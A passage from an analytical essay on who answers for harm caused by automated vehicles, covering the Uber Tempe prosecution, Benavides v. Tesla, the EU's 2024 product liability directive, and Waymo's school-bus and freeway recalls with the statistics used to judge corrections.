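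Other replies rely less on prediction. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that people decide who must answer for a technology, so a responsibility gap arises only if they allow it. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed that everyone who uses automated cars should share the cost of the risk, for example through a tax or compulsory insurance. It also seems fair that a company that profits from putting a risk on the street should pay when it causes harm. This last argument is strong for compensation but weak for punishment, because earning money from a car doesn't make anyone guilty of a crash.

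Sometimes nobody can be blamed, as with the undiscoverable fault that broke the cyclist's wrist, but the injured person can still be compensated. Altunyaldiz similarly separates blame from compensation in *Legal aspects of “autonomous” vehicles*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. If the person in the car was not driving, and the car followed its design and the regulations, there may be nobody to convict. The report suggests looking for alternatives to criminal liability in such cases, and considers strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, as a way to compensate the injured. Shany warns that the difficulty of finding a responsible person in a long chain of suppliers may weaken the right to an effective remedy. Strict liability reduces this risk because the injured person does not have to find who made the mistake.

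### The moral crumple zone and the Uber operator

When blame is hard to place, people may put it on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the operators made real errors that badly designed systems had helped to cause.

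The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description in many ways. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, without explaining why. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years' supervised probation. Nobody else was charged, although Uber had decided to halve the crew, limit the braking and not to review the operators' videos.

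However, she had more control than the term suggests. As the NTSB concluded, she could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. Watching television after agreeing to watch the road is wrong, even if long hours of uneventful driving make it more tempting. The objection is that she alone faced charges, even though her conduct explains only why nobody intervened that evening, and the company's choices put every pedestrian its test cars met at greater risk.

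A prosecution of Uber might still have failed. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, and prosecutors would have had to show such a departure in decisions by many people, most of whom knew only part of the design. A law that penalises a company for specific conduct, such as failing to monitor its operators, would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove that the conduct caused the death.

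Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person who sits in the driving seat while an authorised car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from offences that arise from the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It doesn't cover other duties, such as insuring the car. The Act also makes it an offence for the responsible company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. This puts criminal liability closer to the people who know how the system works. But a user-in-charge who responds too late can still be blamed for the system's failure, so the length of the warning matters a great deal.

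### Who must prove what

An injured pedestrian usually needs money before anyone has decided who is to blame. How hard that money is to get depends mainly on what she must prove.

| Route | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who owed her reasonable care failed to take it and so caused her injury | Finding the careless choice among thousands of engineering decisions |
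| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused her injury | Getting the data and paying experts to interpret them |
| British insurer-pays-first rule | An automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | Disputes about what "caused" means |
| Criminal prosecution | Nothing herself; the state must prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt | Proving a company's guilt, and a conviction may bring her no money |

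Negligence law works well for human drivers because a court can compare the driver's conduct with what a careful driver would have done. When an automated driving system was driving, an injured person could argue that the company tested or supervised the system carelessly, or ask the court to compare the car's driving with a careful human's. Courts have little experience with that second comparison, and the outcome can depend on which kind of driver they use as the benchmark. In a product liability claim, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the car was defective.

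Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It is better placed than the injured person to pursue that claim because it has money and technical advisers and deals with many similar cases. If the injured person was partly to blame, the compensation falls accordingly. The main uncertainty is whether the vehicle caused the accident, which the Act leaves largely to the courts. For example, if a man runs out from behind a bus and the car brakes as well as any machine could, the insurer may argue that he, not the car, caused the accident.

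### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A case in Florida shows how much work it can take to prove a defect. It concerned Level 2 driver assistance, so a human was legally in charge of the car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the August 2025 verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

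The plaintiffs needed Tesla's "snapshot" of the crash, a package of data from which engineers can make a video of what the car detected and planned. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how long it took to get:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot to Tesla after the crash |
| April 2021 | Benavides's family sues Tesla |
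| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin asking Tesla for the crash data |
| March and May 2024 | Two hearings take place; at the second, Tesla says it has no more log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the car's computers from the highway patrol |
| After an inspection in October 2024 | Their experts recover the snapshot and find that Tesla had received it |
| April 2025 | The judge orders Tesla to pay the costs |

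In *Benavides*, Tesla said it had searched its servers for the crash data under two identification numbers and found nothing. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. The judge found Tesla negligent but did not find enough evidence that it had wilfully withheld the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its central database. A hacker working for the plaintiffs found the key data within minutes on a copy of the car's Autopilot computer. Electrek reports that in October 2025 a different Florida judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two disclosure orders in another death case. That finding is easily confused with the milder one in *Benavides*.

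The recovered data did not settle who was right. As Thadani and Siddiqui describe the video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres), and planned a path straight through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, a car covers these distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, or almost four seconds at that speed. Tesla argued that the video proved an attentive driver could have reacted, while the plaintiffs argued that it proved the car had failed to warn the driver. Both claims can be true, and the jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility.

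The plaintiffs said the car should also have had a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defect. Under one, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without that design. Florida judges the product by the state of knowledge when the company made it.

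The business groups argue that these features were not customary in 2019, that extra braking could have caused false alarms, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. Their best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's assistance. But a feature can be reasonable before it is customary. General Motors had offered an assistance system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver's attention. That system would not have been available on a road like the one in Key Largo, so McGee would have had less reason to think he could look away, though nobody can know whether he would have behaved differently.

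### What the jury's figures mean

The verdict of about $243 million against Tesla consisted of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury put the total loss at about $129 million, but Tesla owed only its share, $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, although the money goes to the plaintiffs. McGee had already settled separately with the plaintiffs.

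Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages to $127.8 million and the total to about $170 million. The states and the business groups say huge awards discourage companies from developing safety technology. That could happen, but a company that expects to pay nothing when people misuse its product in predictable ways has little reason to make misuse harder. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry dates from 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

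The verdict is a limited guide to robotaxi cases. It doesn't bind other courts, and Tesla's main defence was that the driver had to supervise the car. A robotaxi company can't use that defence, because its car has no driver. In a robotaxi case, a jury would have to divide McGee's two-thirds of the responsibility among the company, its suppliers, other road users and perhaps the victim. The dispute over data would matter even more, because there would be no driver to testify.

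### The European rules from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) addresses the problem the Florida plaintiffs faced, that the company holds the evidence against itself. It replaces the 1985 product liability rules, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and expressly states that software is a product. heise online's *Update for liability law* explains the German draft law with the example of faulty software in an autonomous vehicle. Under the draft, it will no longer matter whether a physical part or a line of code caused the damage.

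A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets while the parties use this evidence. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is important because an injured pedestrian might otherwise receive several terabytes of sensor data without the software to read them.

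The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent this kind of harm.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, and she shows that a defect is likely.

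A car that mounts an empty pavement in clear weather has plainly malfunctioned. A pedestrian injured by a car that braked half a second late would probably need one of the other conditions for presuming a defect, because late braking is not plainly a malfunction. A court can sometimes also presume the causal link, for example if the injury is typical of a defect she has established. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

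The first condition could have changed the dispute in Florida. Because Tesla had failed to produce the snapshot, the plaintiffs asked the judge to treat the defect as established. She refused, partly because they had not shown bad faith. The European Union's presumption doesn't mention bad faith, so a company that carelessly loses its crash data may have to prove that its car was not defective. Courts have not yet decided what happens if the company finds the data later, as Tesla did.

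The Directive also extends liability over the life of the software. A company can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A robotaxi company that updates its fleet every few weeks could rarely use the defence. It may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless national law excludes that argument. This argument depends on whether the defect was discoverable, so a company can't rely on having tested too little.

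A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This rule is sensible because a company might delay a correction if it feared the correction would be treated as an admission of a defect. But a court must consider a recall when deciding whether the product was defective, so the company's lawyers may still worry about announcing one.

The Directive also differs from Florida law in that a third party's conduct doesn't reduce what the company owes the injured person. If such a rule had applied to *Benavides*, the plaintiffs could have claimed the full $129 million in compensation from Tesla, leaving Tesla to pursue McGee. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

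The deadline for suing can fall after the car's data has been deleted. A claimant has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, normally up to ten years after the product's release. If a software fault comes to light four years after a crash, she may still be able to sue, but Germany's three-year storage limit for Level 3 cars would have passed and the car's records may no longer exist.

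National parliaments have to turn the Directive into law by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive directly in a claim against a private company. Cars already on the market stay under the old rules. A claimant could argue that a new software version released for an old car is a new product, but a court will have to decide that.

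### One pedestrian in London and Miami

Suppose a robotaxi hits a woman as she steps out from between two parked vans at night. She breaks her pelvis and can't work for a year. Witnesses disagree about whether the car could have stopped. The table compares what would happen in London, once the British scheme is fully working, with what would happen in Miami.

| | London | Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she claims against | The car's insurer | The robotaxi company, and perhaps its suppliers |
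| What she must prove | That the car was driving itself and caused the accident | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused her injury |
| Evidence she needs | Medical records, witnesses and basic data about the crash | The same, plus detailed logs, design documents and experts |
| Who holds the car's data | The company; the insurer needs them to recover its money | The company; she needs them herself |
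| Likely delay | Months for a first payment if the insurer accepts the claim; often years for the final sum | Often years; more than six from crash to verdict in *Benavides* |

The delay in London would come partly from her injury, because nobody can calculate lost earnings until doctors know how well she will recover. British courts can order an interim payment. Most claims in Miami settle, so they end sooner than *Benavides* did. But if she settles early, she negotiates before seeing the logs and may accept too little.

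The rules on shared fault can make an even bigger difference. Suppose her losses are 400,000 in the local currency.

| Who else was at fault | London insurer pays | Miami company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| The woman, 25 percent | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| The woman, 60 percent | 160,000 | Nothing |
| Another driver, 30 percent | 400,000 | 280,000 |

In Florida, a person who is more than half to blame for her own injury generally recovers nothing, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the other driver fled, as in the Cruise crash, she may never collect the remaining 120,000. If a reviewer assigned her a little more of the blame, she could lose her whole award in Miami, but her London award would shrink only slightly.

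A woman hit by a self-driving car can get compensation much more easily in London than in Miami. But the British system can pay her without anyone establishing why the car hit her, and the insurer may settle its own dispute with the manufacturer in private. The system therefore depends on independent inspectors to find and publish the reasons, and they may not investigate an injury like hers. In Miami, her lawyers can question engineers under oath and show the car's logs to a jury.

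### What compensation leaves undone

Benavides's sister, Neima, told Thadani and Siddiqui that she and Angulo had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how the company had treated them. She said the verdict brought relief, but "it doesn't change anything for us". Few injured people can afford to refuse such an offer, so most will never get an account of what happened if that requires a public trial.

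A useful explanation to the woman hit by the robotaxi would cover when the car detected her, why it did not stop, whether anybody knew of the weakness, and what the company has changed. It should come from a person who has read the review, because an automatically generated summary can inform her but can't take responsibility for putting the car on her street. That person should also be able to answer her questions, since the written findings may not cover what she most wants to know. She may want to hear that she was not to blame, for example, or to point out that the account has her walking in the wrong direction.

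Companies have a legal reason to avoid such meetings, since a claimant may use an honest answer as evidence. English law partly deals with this by providing that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. Regulators could go further and require an operator to give an account within, say, 60 days of a serious injury, even if the injured person has not made a claim. The first account might have to leave some causes undetermined, but it would still be better than hearing nothing until an insurer makes an offer.

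Confidential settlements can also keep information from people outside the agreement. Uber settled on undisclosed terms with the Tempe victim's husband and daughter within two weeks. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla had settled at least four other cases before trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes two more confidential settlements, one in June over a pedestrian's death and one in September 2026 over a Tesla that hit a fire engine while using Autopilot. Reporting duties continue after a settlement, so regulators may still learn that a crash happened. But internal messages, test results and engineers' testimony may stay in the lawyers' files, and the next injured person then has to pay experts to find the same fault.

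There are good reasons to allow settlements, which can get injured people paid years earlier and spare relatives from watching the crash in court. The amount and the medical details can stay private without harming anyone else, but other road users may need the crash data and the evidence of a defect to avoid the same injury. A 1990 Florida law makes agreements unenforceable if they conceal a public hazard, but someone has to know enough about the hazard to challenge the agreement. The European Union's Directive creates a public database of final judgments by national appeal and supreme courts, which will contain nothing about cases that settle. A simpler rule would require the company to give the regulator the technical evidence before a settlement takes effect, and let the regulator share it with later claimants.

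## Correcting the whole fleet and checking that the correction worked

When engineers correct an ADS, they change every car that receives the new software, often within days, so one review can determine how cars behave in thousands of later encounters. An update can also spread a new fault just as quickly.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo corrected its whole fleet and checked that the correction worked. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August, the company produced a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. In combination with the existing feature, the new release could make a car that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past it. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all 3,067 cars that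 received the release had the fault.

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first, but this works poorly for rare faults. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or 286,000 a day. If an update caused one dangerous mistake per 100,000 miles and every car received it at once, the fleet would make about three such mistakes a day. A test group of 1 percent of the cars would drive 2,860 miles a day, so engineers would wait 35 days on average for the first mistake. A longer trial would catch more faults, but it would also delay the update for the other cars, which is harmful when the update is an urgent correction.

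### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | How quickly it works | What someone has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | Hours or days | A likely danger in certain places or conditions, even if nobody knows the cause | The company, or a regulator such as the California DMV |
| Software change | Days to install, but often weeks to write and test | What causes the fault, and that the new version removes it | The company |
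| Recall | Weeks or months | A defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk | The company, or NHTSA after an investigation |
| Suspension | Immediately | A danger too serious or widespread for narrower limits | The company, or the authority that issued the permit |

Limiting the conditions in which the cars drive is usually the best first step because it doesn't require understanding the fault. In early 2026, Waymo learned that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. It had no software remedy yet, so it tightened the cars' weather limits and changed their maps. NHTSA reports that every affected car had these interim changes by 20 April. Regulators can also impose limits. Under rules it announced in April 2026, the California DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions, so it no longer has to choose between a warning and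 a suspension.

Unlike a recall of private cars, a robotaxi recall doesn't require anyone to write to owners or book a garage, because the company owns the cars and can update their software by radio. The software change often comes before the recall. Waymo had corrected every car with the school-bus fault by 17 November 2025, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The recall still put the cause, the dates and the company's decisions on public record. Recalls also bring later scrutiny. When Waymo recalled cars for another fault in June 2026, NHTSA's letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), included a reminder that the company owed eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

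### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, given how far the fleet had driven.

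Waymo's engineers were also investigating the problem that month, because their monitoring showed cars passing stopped school buses more often. They found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident that Waymo traced to the fault. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, and no collisions.

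The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses since the start of the school year. The Robot Report quotes the district's letter, which says one car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo told the district about the update on 5 November, though some of those cars may not have received it yet. School Transportation News reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district demanded on 20 November that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it had finished the correction.

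Waymo refused, and when it announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The number of illegal school bus passes in Austin had reached 20 by then, as CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and it rose to 24 by mid-January.

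One of the January incidents had a cause that the recall report doesn't mention. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened on the morning of 12 January:

1. An empty Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction to a school bus, stopped for it correctly.
2. The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
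3. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
4. The car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

In this case, the ADS had stopped the car and referred the decision to a human assistant, who got it wrong. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The NTSB's preliminary account establishes what the assistant answered but not why, and the Board has not yet determined a probable cause. The assistant may have had a poor picture, too little time or too little training. Each problem would need a different correction, none of which would change how the car predicts what a bus will do.

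On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 cars, to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the agency kept the total confidential, and quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March".

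NHTSA and Waymo can both be right if the November update fixed only part of the problem and Waymo fixed the rest by March. Waymo's reply is decent evidence of improvement in Austin, where cameras on the buses film cars that pass illegally. It is weaker evidence elsewhere, because violations lead to citations only if someone notices them, and few school buses run in the summer. The query has to establish what caused the later incidents, because a second fault would need its own remedy even if the first correction worked.

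### California closes the freeways

Waymo's trouble with roadworks also returned after a recall, but this time a regulator took the cars off the affected roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the early history. In April 2026, six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. In June it recalled 3,871 cars and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when uncertain. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

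The incidents started again in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrections. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect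 and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes, and so far the only remedy is to keep them off freeways.

The ban may move some risk elsewhere. A passenger who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway may now go by city streets, with more pedestrians and cyclists, or ride with a tired human driver. Those risks are real but diffuse, while the danger to people working on foot beside fast traffic is specific. The company had also already told regulators once that it had dealt with that danger.

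The main difference from the school-bus case is that in California, Waymo must show that its remedy works before its cars return to the freeway. In Austin, the cars kept driving past schools while NHTSA gathered evidence that the remedy might have failed. The school district wanted a limit of about eight hours a day but could not impose one. Trusting a company's first correction is reasonable if the tests look sound. But if the same kind of incident recurs, the company should have to prove that its second correction works before the cars return to those conditions.

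### A test for a remedy

A company can test a correction in four steps. The school-bus fault shows what each involves.

1. **Replay the old event.** Engineers run the new software on the recorded sensor data and check that the car stays where it is. The original recording soon stops being useful, because the old software drove the car forward and the cameras moved with it. Engineers have to generate what the sensors would have detected from a stationary car.
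2. **Vary the event.** In Atlanta the car came from a side street, and in the January incident in Austin it came from the opposite direction. Engineers should also try low sun, a stop arm partly hidden by a lorry, and other drivers who ignore the bus. People who didn't write the correction should choose some of the variations.
3. **Look for new faults.** The old feature existed to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A car that is now more reluctant to move might hold up an ambulance. Engineers can run both versions on thousands of ordinary recordings and have people review every case in which the versions behave differently.
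4. **Compare rates on the road.** Reviewers count how often the problem occurs per opportunity, before and after the change.

Checking that a correction worked should include testing how the car responds to the people who assist it remotely. If engineers had replayed the January incident with the driving software alone, the car would have stopped for the bus and passed the test. They would have found the weakness only by giving the car a wrong answer from remote assistance. A safer design might require a second assistant to agree before a car drives past anything that could be a school bus, even if that means a minute's delay.

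The freeway case shows why the fourth step has to last long enough to catch problems that appear late. Waymo resumed service nine days after it began to install the June software. The eight incidents that Rivers reports came more than three months later, so a trial of a few weeks might well have missed them.

### Why a rising count can hide an improvement

Raw counts can badly mislead when a fleet is growing or the periods compared differ in length. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and NHTSA's query. Invented figures can illustrate the problem.

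| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 8 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Miles driven | 16 million | 160 million |
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Violations | 12 | 30 |
| Violations per million miles | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, 71 percent of the violations happened after the correction, even though the cars had become a third as likely to commit one when they met a stopped bus. NHTSA's statement that most incidents came afterwards is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the correction achieved nothing. Still, a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and a company with 30 further violations could not claim to have done that.

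This fault should also be measured per encounter with a school bus rather than per mile. The rate per mile in the table falls by 75 percent, but the rate per encounter falls by 67 percent, because the longer period includes the summer holidays, when the cars kept driving but met few school buses. Comparing May with July would show a large drop in the rate per mile even if the software had not changed. Faults at closed lanes should likewise be measured per closure that the cars approached.

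The real figures from Austin are too limited for this comparison. The district counted 14 violations from the start of the school year to 5 November, and five from 20 November to the middle of January. The lower count may not mean a lower rate of violations, because schools were closed for part of the later period and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Waymo could work out that number from its recordings, and NHTSA should ask for it.

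A small sample can also make a useless correction look successful. If cars used to commit 1.5 violations per 1,000 encounters, they have a 22 percent chance of committing none in the next 1,000 even if nothing has improved. By the sampling rule for rare faults, reviewers need about 2,000 encounters without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen.

### What the fleet's average can show

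Waymo defends its safety record mainly by comparing it with that of human drivers. Potter cites the company's figures of 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the 82 percent figure is based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

The result depends on which human drivers Waymo uses for comparison. Its researchers have built their benchmarks mainly from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the areas where the cars operate, with adjustments for unreported crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain why location matters in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. In San Francisco, one company first tested its cars in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After it launched a commercial service, the cars drove mostly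 in busier districts, where the human crash rate was over 30 percent above the average. Using the county average throughout would have made the cars look too safe at first and too dangerous later.

An error of that size would not overturn Waymo's result. If the benchmark were 30 percent too high, the true reduction in injury crashes would be 77 percent instead of 82 percent. The benchmark would have to be more than five times its true value for the advantage to disappear.

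Critics have two stronger objections than the choice of district. One is that beating the average human driver is easier than driving as well as a careful and competent person. The other is that Waymo supplies the data. Scanlon and his four co-authors all work for Waymo, but they call for independent researchers to have access to the data and for companies to publish their benchmarks in advance. Waymo has let outsiders download its crash and mileage data since late 2024, and Scanlon and his co-authors knew of no other company that did so. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage, which should make such comparisons depend less on what companies choose to release.

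The school-bus and closed-lane incidents didn't make the injury figures worse either, because the cars hit nobody. A fleet could have an excellent crash record and still have a fault that will eventually kill a child.

### Why a good average does not excuse a fault

Scanlon and colleagues mention airbags, which saved many lives but killed some people. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. Another researcher attributed 320 deaths up to the start of 2009 to airbags going off. Although airbags were clearly beneficial on average, engineers still changed the design to protect people who sat too close or in the wrong position, because they could avoid some of the deaths and keep nearly all the benefit.

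The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi. Suppose a fleet causes 100 injuries a year where human drivers would have caused 550, and five of the 100 result from a fault that engineers can correct. Avoiding 450 injuries is a reason to keep the fleet running, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault in place, since correcting it would reduce the number to 95. A person injured because of the fault is entitled to compare the car with the same car after the correction, and the company can't answer her by citing its average.

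The fleet's average safety matters when choosing between remedies. If the fleet is much safer than human drivers, suspending all of it because of one fault would put passengers back into more dangerous cars. A narrow restriction removes the fault and keeps most of the benefit. Before Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall, it looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison could help the board decide whether to take the cars off the road until they were fixed, but not whether to fix them.

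### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet learns about them slowly. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule of three to the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues give a rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers the distance to about 250 million miles.

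Waymo's 270 million miles seem to fall within this range, but the calculation assumes that nobody died. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Hardly anyone would blame the robotaxi, but the US death rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, a fleet needs about 435 million miles to show with the same confidence that it matches the 2013 rate, and with two it needs about 578 million. A company may exclude deaths that its cars did not cause, but it then has to exclude the same kind of death from the human figure.

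A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would also probably fail this test, since it has a 78 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. One death therefore doesn't show that a fleet is dangerous. Zero deaths wouldn't show that the latest software is safe either, because Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, and from city streets far more than from country roads, where much of the danger to human drivers lies. Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, is among the engineers who have long warned against claims about deaths based on too few miles.

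Reviewers can learn sooner from events that are more common than deaths, such as serious injuries and near misses, but only if those events have the same causes as the deaths. A car that rarely bumps into other vehicles may still have a fault like the one that made the Cruise car drag a woman along the road. Nobody would have predicted that fault from the Cruise car's record of minor bumps.

### Rules that change after each crash

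A company's correction normally reaches only its own cars. If Waymo teaches its fleet to stay behind a school bus, another company's cars may still drive past one. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes "crash-adaptive" regulation, in which NHTSA would update its safety standards after crashes to spread such lessons. The agency would reconstruct each crash in simulation from the data the cars record, then use the results to revise its requirements for all manufacturers.

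The argument builds on the economist Steven Shavell's work on when lawsuits control a risk better than regulation does. For human drivers, lawsuits work better, partly because an agency can't know what happened in millions of cars. Fodouop argues that automated cars change two of Shavell's factors. An agency can find out exactly what happened, because the cars record it, and can do so cheaply by connecting to systems that manufacturers already use to improve their software. Courts struggle to get this information, and companies often settle before anyone sees it. In *Benavides*, for example, the plaintiffs needed years to obtain data that Tesla had received soon after the crash.

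Fodouop is also right that NHTSA has made poor use of the data cars can record. In its 2021 reporting order, the agency asked companies to describe crashes in a text box on a PDF form, although a car's sensors can produce a terabyte of data in less than an hour. Companies can easily slant a written account, as Cruise's reports showed.

The proposal's trigger is too narrow, because a regulator that waited for crashes would have learned nothing from the school-bus or freeway faults. Violations and near misses should also be triggers, at least when they show a pattern.

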